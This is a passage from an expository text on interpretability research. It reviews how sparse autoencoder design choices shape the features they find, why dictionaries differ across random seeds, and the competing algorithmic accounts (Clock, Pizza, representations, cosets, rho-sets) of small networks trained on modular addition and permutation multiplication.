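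Researchers have to choose the dictionary size, the sparsity level, the activation rule and the training data. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) used dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 entries for the same layer of GPT-2 small. Raising λ, the weight on the sparsity penalty, leaves fewer entries active but increases the reconstruction error. The activation rule, which turns the autoencoder's raw scores into strengths, can be ReLU, as in the small networks above. JumpReLU sets any score below a learned threshold to zero, and TopK keeps only the k highest scores, so it needs no sparsity penalty. The training data determine which activations the autoencoder has to reconstruct.

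A small example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a layer has four numbers, which record whether an object is red, blue, a circle or a square. A red circle gives (1, 0, 1, 0). Here are two dictionaries with four entries each, all of length 1:

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | red, blue, circle, square | red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square |
| Strengths for a red circle | red 1, circle 1 | red circle 1.41 |
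| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of strengths | 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild all four objects perfectly. If the loss penalises the sum of the strengths, B has the lower loss. With a TopK rule that allows two active entries, their losses are equal, and the random starting point could determine which one the autoencoder learns. With three colours and three shapes, A would need six entries and B nine, so the dictionary size could also affect which one it learns. Leask and colleagues use this three-by-three example to show why larger dictionaries may learn combinations.

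The result also depends on the data. If the layer also had to represent a patch of red with no shape, A could rebuild it exactly, but B's squared error would be at least 1/3. More varied inputs would therefore favour A. They still wouldn't show whether the network treats colour and shape separately, because that depends on what later neurons read from the layer, which the loss doesn't measure.

### Same data, different seeds

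If dictionaries recovered a unique set of features, two autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights should learn the same entries. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order. They matched the entries of the two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this once using the directions the autoencoders read and once using the directions they write. An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

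Two autoencoders trained with different seeds shared only 42% of their dictionary entries for a layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% for a layer of Llama 3 8B with a larger dictionary. Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched entries slowly. With nine seeds for the Pythia layer, about 35% of a dictionary's entries still had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries.

Many of these orphan entries looked sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 when a language model used it to pick out the right texts. The nearest entry in the other dictionary responded to short fragments inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second autoencoder would have had no reason to suspect the citation entry existed.

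Later studies report very different amounts of overlap, partly because they measure it differently. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, averaged the similarity of matched pairs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on a layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each entry reappeared. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used a stricter threshold.

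| Study | Entries | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | similarity of at least 0.7, reading and writing | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | same | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 | similarity of at least 0.7, writing only | about 75% |
| *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* | 16,384 | similarity above 0.9, writing only | 19.8% |
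| Song and colleagues, Pythia-160M | 16,384 | average similarity of matched pairs | 0.80 |

The average of 0.80 in the last row could come from a dictionary in which four-fifths of the entries had perfect matches, or from one in which every entry had a rough match, so it does not mean that 80% of entries were shared. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* reports that overlap between seeds rose with training, so a low figure may partly reflect too little training. But it also reports that overlap between two runs with the same starting weights and different data orders fell to 30% as training went on.

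The studies also disagree about how the TopK activation rule affects consistency across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK made dictionaries more dependent on the seed than ReLU did, while Song and colleagues found TopK among the most consistent designs. Song and colleagues tuned each design's settings for consistency before comparing them, which may explain part of the difference.

### What survives a change of seed

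Gerasimov and colleagues asked whether the unstable entries matter. They called an entry stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Unstable entries were active less often, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing unstable entries harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many to allow for their rarity. As with single neurons, such averages could still hide rare but important entries.

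More surprisingly, the unstable entries in different dictionaries covered much the same region of activation space. This can happen, for example, if a layer's activations lie in a plane and spread evenly in all directions. One dictionary could have entries at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each can rebuild any point exactly from the two entries on either side of it, with the same average penalty. But every entry is at least 60° from every entry in the other dictionary, so their similarity is at most 0.5. A researcher using a threshold of 0.7 would find no matches.

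More activations of the same kind would confirm that the activations lie in that plane, but they would never give us a reason to prefer one of these dictionaries over the other. A structural claim about the region can therefore be secure even when claims about the individual features are not. The regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found were much less compact than a plane. By their measure, the unstable entries spanned about 60% as many dimensions as the whole layer, which leaves many ways for dictionaries to differ.

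### Splitting, stitching and absorption

The features extracted also depend on the dictionary's size. An entry for mathematics in a small dictionary may become separate entries for algebra and geometry in a larger one. This is called feature splitting, and it is a problem because larger dictionaries do more than add detail.

Leask and colleagues tested this by "stitching" entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the entry had added information that the small dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the entry had duplicated information already there. Entries with no close counterpart in the small dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction, so the small dictionary was incomplete. At a similarity threshold of 0.7, 657 of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary had no counterpart in a dictionary half its size. One of these entries was active on "make sure".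 The small dictionary's error was 0.589 higher on text containing that phrase than on other text, about twice the increase for the larger dictionary.

Another fault of the larger dictionaries was that some of their entries could be broken down into parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a meta-autoencoder with 2,304 entries, on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original entry from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

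This is good evidence that the larger dictionary's entries are not atomic, but it doesn't show that the smaller parts are the true features. The meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and its parts also depend on the chosen size and sparsity. The result also doesn't show that the network itself combines Germany and electricity to represent Einstein.

A label can also be wrong in a way that is hard to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry that seemed to detect words beginning with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 means that a detector catches every case and nothing else. But the entry was inactive on "short", even though the model could spell it and a probe could read the word's first letter from the activations.

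A separate entry for "short" supplied the "starts with S" information instead. It pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but it activated about five times as strongly as the usual S entry, so it contributed about as much of that direction. Removing it affected the model's preference for the right letter far more than removing any other entry. When Chanin and colleagues first subtracted the S component from its direction, removing what remained had little effect.

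Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and attribute it to the sparsity penalty. Whenever "short" occurs, "starts with S" is also true, so the autoencoder can use one fewer active entry by storing both in one direction, just as dictionary B stores red and circle together. In a toy test with four known features, the autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only with another, the more specific feature absorbed the more general one. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

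Someone who looked only at when the S entry was active might have concluded that the network did not treat "short" as an S word. The spelling test showed that the entry was inactive on "short" because of a fault in the dictionary. The researchers had to choose an ability to test and know the right answers, but they did not need a theory of how the network spells.

### The geometry each design assumes

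*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every autoencoder design is based on an assumption about how a network arranges its concepts, and will miss concepts arranged differently.

With ReLU or JumpReLU, an entry is active when a weighted sum of the activations passes a threshold, so the activations that turn it on all lie on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts produce values near 1, 2 and 3 along a line. A single threshold can separate the 1s or the 3s from the rest, but not the 2s. Hindupur and colleagues built a two-dimensional version with clusters of points. The best ReLU and JumpReLU entries scored a perfect F1 of 1 on a concept that a flat boundary could separate, and no more than 0.5 on one that it couldn't.

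TopK assumes that every concept needs the same number of active entries, k. Hindupur and colleagues tested this on five clusters, which had 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. A k large enough for the 126-dimensional cluster would therefore allow far more active entries than the 6-dimensional cluster needs.

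Hindupur and colleagues then designed an autoencoder, SpaDE, to avoid both problems. Its entries respond to how close the activations are to a learned point, and the number of active entries can vary. It scored 1 on both concepts in the two-dimensional test and also did best on a small language model and an image model. But SpaDE is built on the assumption that distance separates concepts, and they warn that it can produce entries for special cases instead of general ones.

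Their comparison also depended on knowing the right concepts beforehand. They had made the clusters themselves, and they used parts of speech as the concepts for the language model and image classes for the image model. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts a large language model represents. If a design scores badly on a proposed concept, the design may have missed it, or the network may not use it.

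*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes a related choice between treating concepts as directions and treating them as points. For a concept that lies along a curve, such as the position of Goodfire's car on a hill, an ordinary autoencoder needs a group of directions whose combinations include the whole curve. A point-based method places landmarks along the curve. Neither method has a single entry for "position", so an auditor who labelled entries one at a time could miss the concept.

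### Interpretable entries in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether the real features can be identified by how easily people understand them (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025, revised January 2026). They trained autoencoders on networks that had learned nothing.

"Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers" compares trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to several random versions of them. Some versions had the model's weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. The researchers took 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model describe what activated each one. The language model then had to use the description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that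 activated the feature.

In many settings, the scores for trained and random networks were similar, and in the largest model they overlapped. The test could still detect a complete lack of structure, since scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues replaced the input for each word with fresh random noise every time. In the smallest models, the gap between trained and random networks was clearer.

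An entry can score well by responding to one particular word, and a random network preserves enough information about its input words to make such entries possible. Heap and colleagues did find that entries in the later layers of trained models tended to respond to a wider range of words than entries in random networks, which usually responded to one or a few.

Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average interpretability score does not prove that a dictionary has found anything the network learned. They say this does not mean that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that an autoencoder might be describing a random network correctly, since even random weights transform their inputs. Their results weaken interpretability as evidence that a feature was learned, but any particular entry in a trained model's dictionary could still be a learned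 feature.

### The strong feature hypothesis

The hope that a dictionary could list everything in a network rests on what critics call the strong feature hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network computes entirely with directions, and each direction stands for one variable that people can understand on its own. If this were true, a complete list of features would fully describe the network, and a safety team could read through it for anything dangerous. Paulo and Belrose cite the hope that such a list might let researchers check that "a model will never lie".

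There is plenty of evidence for the much weaker claim that networks represent *some* features as directions, but finding more examples does little to show that networks represent features only as directions. A larger dictionary doesn't settle the matter either. A dictionary with one entry for every activation in the training data could reconstruct each activation from a single entry, but we would learn nothing from it.

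Some variables may also make sense only as part of a procedure. If a network repeated a step several times and kept count, the counter would be a real variable, but the texts that activated it might have nothing obvious in common. A researcher who judged entries by those texts would probably call the counter uninterpretable. Even when an entry has a clear label, such as "Arabic text", we may not know whether the network is recognising the alphabet or something about the grammar.

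The most far-reaching objection is that a system can know something without storing it anywhere in particular. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. A chess program might always move its knights correctly because of how its operations work together, with no part that represents the rule. Some knowledge has to be tacit, because if using a stored rule always required another stored rule for using it, the program would never make a move.

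This argument shows that not everything can be explicit, but it doesn't show how much is tacit in a real network. Leask and colleagues cite a network that was trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello but represents the state of the board explicitly. According to Chanin and colleagues, later work showed that this representation was linear and that researchers could edit it. Before researchers found the representation, someone could reasonably have guessed that information about the board was only tacit in the network. How the network chooses a move could still be tacit, even though it represents the board explicitly.

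Defenders can fall back on the claim that networks compute entirely with directions, whether or not people can understand them. This is more plausible but harder to test, because researchers mostly recognise a feature by being able to say what it means. Defenders would also have to give up the prospect of a readable list of features, which was the main attraction for safety.

### Four ways to go on

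The simplest reply is that a dictionary can be useful without being unique. Paulo and Belrose call dictionaries useful divisions of activation space, and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and use the one that suits the task. On this approach, the user supplies the functional commitment. Someone who wants to change an object's colour without changing its shape should prefer dictionary A, and someone who wants to detect red circles should prefer B. This works well for detecting or changing a known behaviour. It gives much less support to a claim that a network lacks some kind of feature, since the next dictionary might contain one.

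Song and colleagues think the field should instead aim for consistency and report it routinely. They argue that circuits built from unstable entries are hard to replicate, and that interpreting a new set of entries after every training run wastes effort. Their evidence suggests that much of the instability comes from rare features. In Pythia-160M, the average similarity between runs was 0.51 for the rarest entries and 0.96 for the most common.

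They also give a mathematical reason for optimism. Suppose that every activation really is a combination of at most k directions from one dictionary, and that no activation can be written in two such ways. Then, with sufficiently varied data, any two dictionaries that meet these conditions and rebuild the data perfectly must have the same entries, apart from their order and scale. The theorem's guarantee requires up to

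n = k × C(d, k)²

suitably chosen examples, where d is the number of entries and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For 16,384 entries with only three active at a time, that is more than 10²⁴. In practice far fewer may do. In a synthetic test with 16 true features and three active at a time, TopK recovered them with an average similarity of 0.97 from 50,000 examples, compared with about 940,000 in the formula.

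Requiring consistency means assuming that activations are sparse combinations of a fixed set of directions. It requires no view about what the network does with them, so it can't guarantee that the entries are the ones the network uses. Since absorption lowers the loss, every seed might absorb "starts with S" in the same way, and the dictionaries would then be consistently wrong. Inconsistent dictionaries can also be accurate. When Song and colleagues gave an autoencoder twice as many entries as there were true features, the entries matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95 but matched those from another run with only 0.77, because the runs had picked different good ways to represent the same feature.

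Another option is to include the network's behaviour in the objective. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* trains dictionaries to preserve the network's output, not just to rebuild one layer's activations. The 2024 paper reports that its training runs were robust to the choice of seed, although it compared only two. This approach assumes that a feature must affect the output. That requirement would exclude a direction that varies a lot but that no later layer uses. It would not distinguish between dictionaries A and B, because both rebuild the activations perfectly and so leave the output unchanged.

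Parameter decomposition looks for parts in the weights instead of the activations. It writes a network's weights W as a sum of components:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

The components must add up to the original weights. The method is also designed to keep each component simple and to minimize the number that the network needs on any one input.

This could settle the coloured-shapes example. Suppose the next layer has one neuron that reads only "red" and another that reads only "circle". The natural components are then the weights into each neuron, and the network needs only one of them for a red square or a blue circle. That supports dictionary A. If the next layer instead has a neuron for each combination, such as relu(red + circle − 1), a red circle activates only one of the four, which supports B. The earlier layer's activations are identical in both cases, so training a dictionary to reconstruct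 them could not distinguish the two.

Parameter decomposition therefore makes a stronger functional commitment than an ordinary autoencoder. It counts something as a component only if the network needs it to produce the right output on some input. Researchers still have to decide which inputs to include, how simple a component should be, and how much the output may change before a component counts as needed. The last choice also arose with the XOR network, where the answer depended on whether the output was treated as a number or a bit.

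## Rival algorithms in networks trained on group multiplication

Researchers have proposed rival algorithms for the same networks trained on group multiplication, even though they had little reason to disagree about which ability to explain. The task has an exact mathematical definition, and a researcher can check the network's answer to every possible input. Researchers who compare circuits or dictionaries, by contrast, often disagree about which of a network's abilities they should explain.

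### Clock faces and permutations

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements to give an element of the set. One element, the identity, leaves every element unchanged when combined with it. Every element has an inverse, and combining the two gives the identity. The rule is also associative, meaning that (ab)c = a(bc) for any elements a, b and c.

The hours on a clock form a group under addition. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. The identity is 12, and the inverse of 3 is 9. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, and a clock with n hours gives addition modulo n.

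The ways of rearranging a row of cards, called permutations, also form a group. Combining two permutations means doing one and then the other. Five cards have 120 permutations, which form the group S5. Unlike in addition, the order matters. With three cards, swapping the first two and then the last two gives a different result from doing the same swaps in the opposite order.

The network receives two elements as arbitrary labels. The labels don't indicate that 10 comes after 9, or which cards a permutation moves. The network converts each label into a learned list of numbers, called its embedding, and then scores every element of the group. Its answer is the element with the highest score.

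### Adding by angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised these pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through the training data it also got nearly all the others right.

They proposed that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. For inputs *a* and *b* on a clock with *n* hours, the steps are:

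1. The embeddings supply the cosine and sine of wa and wb, where w = 360° × k/n. The whole number k is the frequency.
2. The middle of the network combines them using two trigonometric identities:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The last layer gives each candidate answer *c* the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when *c* is right.
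4. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is worth 30°, so 10 and 3 become 300° and 90°. The identities give:

cos(sum) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(sum) = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, so the answer is 1. But the neighbouring hours, 12 and 2, score 0.87, and a small error could push one of them ahead. A second frequency makes such a mistake less likely. With k = 5, each hour is worth 150°, and 12 and 2 score −0.87. Adding the two sets of scores gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other hour.

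Nanda and colleagues found waves of this kind throughout the network, and its output relied on only five frequencies. A weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over those five explained 95% of the variation in the scores. Replacing the network's scores with this formula reduced its error. Removing the five frequencies made the network perform no better than chance, while removing all the others improved its performance slightly.

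This is strong evidence that the scores have the proposed form, but the evidence for the second step is weaker. Nanda and colleagues showed that the last layer could read cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) from the neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they did not explain how the neurons compute these values.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the Clock and described a second one. They trained two kinds of transformer to add numbers modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can help to multiply numbers from one embedding by numbers from the other, as the identities require. The other had constant attention, so it could only add the embeddings before passing the total to its neurons. Both usually arranged the numbers in circles.

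The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between two points on the circle. For 10 + 3 on the 12-hour clock, the points are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1), and the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07). Its direction from the centre is 15°, and doubling that gives 30°, the angle for 1, which is the answer. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, and these lines divide the disc into slices. The doubling step requires only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute easily.

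The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the inputs are. It is 0.26 for 10 + 3 but 0.97 for 12 + 1, although both sums are 1. The Pizza's scores therefore include an extra factor:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock gives the right answer the same score for both sums, while the Pizza gives it a score nearly four times as high for 12 + 1 as for the other. If the inputs are opposite each other, such as 2 and 8, their midpoint is the centre of the circle and every candidate scores 0 under the Pizza. A network that uses the Pizza needs other frequencies to handle such pairs.

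Zhong and colleagues found this dependence on a − b in the network with constant attention. When they kept only one of the network's circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. When they kept only the circle from the first two principal components of its embeddings (the two directions in which they vary most), its accuracy was 32.8% overall and zero for certain values of a − b. The accuracy of the network with ordinary attention did not vary with a − b.

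The two networks also differed in how much the right answer's score depended on a − b. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no dependence, they scored 0.17 and 0.85, so the contrast was large but not absolute. Other networks seemed to run several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once, or arranged the numbers in lines and more complicated curves.

The Clock and the Pizza both add correctly once a network uses enough frequencies, so a researcher cannot tell them apart from the final answers alone, just as with counting and OR in the XOR network. The difference appears only in the sizes of the scores.

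### Multiplying matrices

A permutation of five cards can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix, with a 1 marking where each card moves and 0s elsewhere. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for one permutation followed by the other. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements in this way. It is irreducible if it doesn't break down into smaller representations.

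Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use irreducible representations to combine elements of any finite group. If ρ(x) is the matrix for element *x*, the steps are:

1. The embeddings convert the inputs *x* and *y* to ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. The neurons multiply these matrices, which gives ρ(xy).
3. The last layer multiplies ρ(xy) by the matrix for the inverse of each candidate *z* and adds up the diagonal entries of the result. The total, called the trace, is highest when z = xy.

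For S5, the networks used two representations most often. The "sign" representation assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest, so it can rule out half of the 120 candidates. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Its trace in step 3 is the number of cards that *z* and the right answer put in the same position, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and every other permutation scores at most 2, because two different permutations of five cards can put at most three cards in the same position.

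Chughtai and colleagues examined one network trained on S5 in detail and reported four kinds of evidence:

- **Scores.** The two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. Keeping only that part cut its loss by 70%.
- **Embeddings.** The embeddings could have varied in 120 independent ways but varied in only 17, the number of entries in a 1 × 1 matrix and a 4 × 4 one.
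- **Neurons.** Of 128 neurons, 119 dealt with the standard representation and seven with the sign, while two were always off. The matrices ρ(xy) could be recovered from the neurons' activations.
- **Ablations.** Removing the part of the activations that matched the standard matrix for *xy* raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that matched ρ(x) and ρ(y) made no difference.

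The same pattern appeared in two architectures trained on seven groups, although the representations a network used varied with its random seed. The Clock is a special case, because a rotation through an angle can be written as a matrix. Each frequency gives a different representation, and the trace of the matrix is twice the Clock's score.

But Chughtai and colleagues mostly left open how ReLU neurons, which only add their inputs, could multiply two matrices in step 2. The original account of modular addition has the same gap.

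### Ruling out cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the same task and kind of network. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as 3, 6, 9 and 12 on the clock. Shifting it by one hour gives 4, 7, 10 and 1, and shifting it again gives 5, 8, 11 and 2. These sets are the subgroup's cosets. In S5, the 24 permutations that leave card 2 in place form a subgroup, and one of its cosets contains all the permutations that move card 2 to position 4.

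Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, summarise the coset reading as follows:

1. Each neuron is associated with one coset, such as "card 2 moves to position 4".
2. The two inputs' contributions to the neuron cancel when their product belongs to that coset.
3. When they don't cancel, the neuron can become active. It then raises the scores of permutations outside the coset relative to those inside it.
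4. Between them, the neurons rule out every permutation except the right one.

The main evidence for the coset reading was that, in the weights, a neuron received nearly the same contribution from any two permutations in the same coset. Stander and colleagues also ran interventions, and the results did not contradict this reading. However, Wu and colleagues got qualitatively similar results when they repeated the interventions on a network for which they knew the coset explanation could not hold. The intervention results therefore gave the coset reading little support, though different results could have counted against it.

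The coset reading also omits the bias and doesn't fully specify the weights. Many choices of weights would make the contributions cancel at the right times, but some of these would also make them nearly cancel at the wrong times, so the network would often fail to rule out a wrong answer. The reading doesn't explain how a network avoids those choices.

### One circuit behind both descriptions

Wu and colleagues found a circuit that fits both descriptions. A version for three cards can be worked by hand. There is one neuron for each combination of a card *i* and a position *j*:

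activation = relu(p − q)

Here the first permutation moves card *i* to position *q*, and the second moves the card at position *p* to position *j*. If *p* = *q*, the two permutations together move card *i* to position *j*, and the neuron is off. If the neuron is active, it subtracts its activation from the score of every permutation that moves card *i* to position *j*.

Suppose the first permutation swaps the cards in positions 1 and 2, and the second swaps those in positions 2 and 3. The nine activations are:

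| | To position 1 | To position 2 | To position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Card 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Card 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each candidate permutation's score falls by the sum of the activations in the three cells it uses, one for each card. The correct permutation moves card 1 to position 3, card 2 to position 1 and card 3 to position 2, so its score does not fall. The score falls by 2 for the permutation that leaves every card in place, and by 1 or 2 for each of the other four.

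This works for any two permutations. For a wrong candidate, the three *p*s are the three *q*s in a different order, so at least one *p* is larger than its *q*, and the candidate loses something.

Both earlier interpretations describe these neurons correctly. Each permutation's contribution depends only on what the permutation does to one card or position, so it is constant over a coset. The contribution is also a combination of entries from the permutation's matrix, because each entry records whether card *i* moves to position *j*. The circuit as a whole computes the product by ruling out the alternatives, and no single neuron multiplies two matrices.

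In the trained networks, the positions correspond to a set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange, which Wu and colleagues call a ρ-set. For the standard representation of S5, the ρ-set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. For S4, the group of permutations of four cards, it is the corners of a tetrahedron. The position numbers 1, 2 and 3 in the example correspond to how far each vector extends along one learned direction.

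They proved that a neuron's input weights have this form exactly when they match both of the earlier descriptions. The two teams had each noticed a real property of the neurons, but neither property was enough to show how the neurons worked together.

The new circuit also explained a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Networks learned the "standard sign" representation of S5 much less often than the standard one, although both have 4 × 4 matrices. The smallest ρ-set for the standard sign representation has ten vectors instead of five, so a complete circuit needs at least 10² = 100 neurons instead of 5² = 25. Ranking all of S5's representations by the size of their smallest ρ-set matches how often networks learned them, but ranking them by matrix size does not. Since Wu and colleagues developed the circuit by examining the weights, this match is good independent support for it.

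### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

An explanation of a network should let us predict the network's behaviour without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used explanations of small transformers, trained to find the largest of several numbers, to prove a lower bound on each transformer's accuracy. Across 102 proof strategies and 151 random seeds, more faithful explanations led to higher bounds, and shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network.

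Wu and colleagues applied the test to group multiplication. A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and the explanation, and then:

1. builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly,
2. finds how far the right answer leads every other answer in the idealised network,
3. calculates how much of that lead the real network could lose by differing from the idealised one,
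4. counts the pairs of inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible loss.

Suppose the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network. In the real network, its score is at most 2 lower, and any wrong answer's score is at most 1 higher. The lead shrinks by at most 3, so the real network must also give the right answer. Its accuracy is therefore at least the share of input pairs that pass this test.

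The guaranteed minimum accuracy holds even if the explanation is wrong, because a wrong explanation produces an idealised network unlike the real one and so a low minimum. Running the real network on every pair would give its exact accuracy without any explanation, so a good explanation should give a minimum nearly as high in less time. The ρ-set explanation saves time because the right answer's lead in the idealised network is the same for every pair, so one run is enough to find it. The time needed grows with the square of the group's size, compared with the cube for running every pair.

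Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. Their average results were:

| Method | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Run every pair | 100% |
| ρ-sets, all networks | 50.4% |
| ρ-sets, networks that fit the explanation on inspection | 91.7% |
| Cosets | 0% |

Running every pair took 2.20 seconds on average, and the ρ-set verifier took 0.75 seconds. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone, including the representation reading.

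The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many did not follow the ρ-set explanation. In some, the learned direction varied between neurons, and in others, some of the necessary neurons were missing. All the networks they examined had neurons that matched both earlier descriptions, but these structural findings did not settle how roughly half the networks got their answers.

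A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one is only weak evidence against it. The coset verifier makes worst-case assumptions about everything the coset reading leaves unspecified, and Wu and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. Gross and colleagues also found that many small errors with no clear pattern can add up and ruin a proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, because a shorter proof tends to give a looser guarantee.

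The test also can't single out one explanation as correct. Two explanations that lead to the same idealised network can support the same proof, even if they differ on what the neurons represent. The proof covers only accuracy, so explaining why the network ranked one wrong answer above another would require a different proof.

### One algorithm or several?

The ρ-set circuit combined the rival interpretations of networks trained to multiply permutations, but the Clock and the Pizza, two algorithms for modular addition, remained separate. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

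The exact Chinese remainder theorem makes it possible to solve a sum by splitting it into smaller ones. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. It also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the answer must also be 1, 5 or 9. These two sets are called cosets, and only 1 is in both, so the answer is 1.

This method doesn't work on a 59-hour clock, because 59 is prime and has no smaller factors to use. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that a neuron responds to similarly. For a neuron with frequency 17, 0 and 7 are neighbours, because 7 × 17 = 119, one more than two full turns of 59. The neuron responds to numbers in a run such as 0, 7, 14 and 21. Neurons with other frequencies respond to different runs, and the right answer is where the runs overlap.

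McCracken and colleagues tested this on transformers designed to produce Clocks and Pizzas, and on simpler networks with one to four layers and no attention. In all of them, the input to most first-layer neurons was close to the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* of the same frequency. Replacing the real inputs with such waves usually didn't reduce accuracy. McCracken and colleagues also proved that the number of frequencies needed to give the correct answer a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of the clock's size, and they found roughly that growth in trained networks. On a 66-hour clock, networks tended to use frequencies that gave exact cosets, as expected if they were approximating the theorem.

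The result about frequencies is the most informative, since a network could have needed many more. One-layer networks without learned embeddings used about half as many frequencies as there were hours, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding embeddings or layers changes this. The claim about approximate cosets is less surprising, because a neuron that follows a single wave and is active only when the wave is high enough will always respond to a run of neighbours on its circle.

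The shared template also doesn't show that the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search procedure that one programmer implements with a queue and another with a linked list. The two programs share a strategy, but predicting which sums are difficult for a network still requires knowing whether it uses a Clock or a Pizza. The Clock and the Pizza are not equivalent in Sun and Toneva's sense either, because a network can fit one without fitting the other.

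Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the Clock does not arise naturally. An observation about ReLU neurons helps to explain why this might be so. Suppose a neuron receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), where φ is a shift that varies from neuron to neuron. Its activation contributes to the score of *c* with weight cos(wc + 2φ). As Wu and colleagues explain, if many neurons have evenly spread shifts, their contributions add up to a multiple of:

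|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

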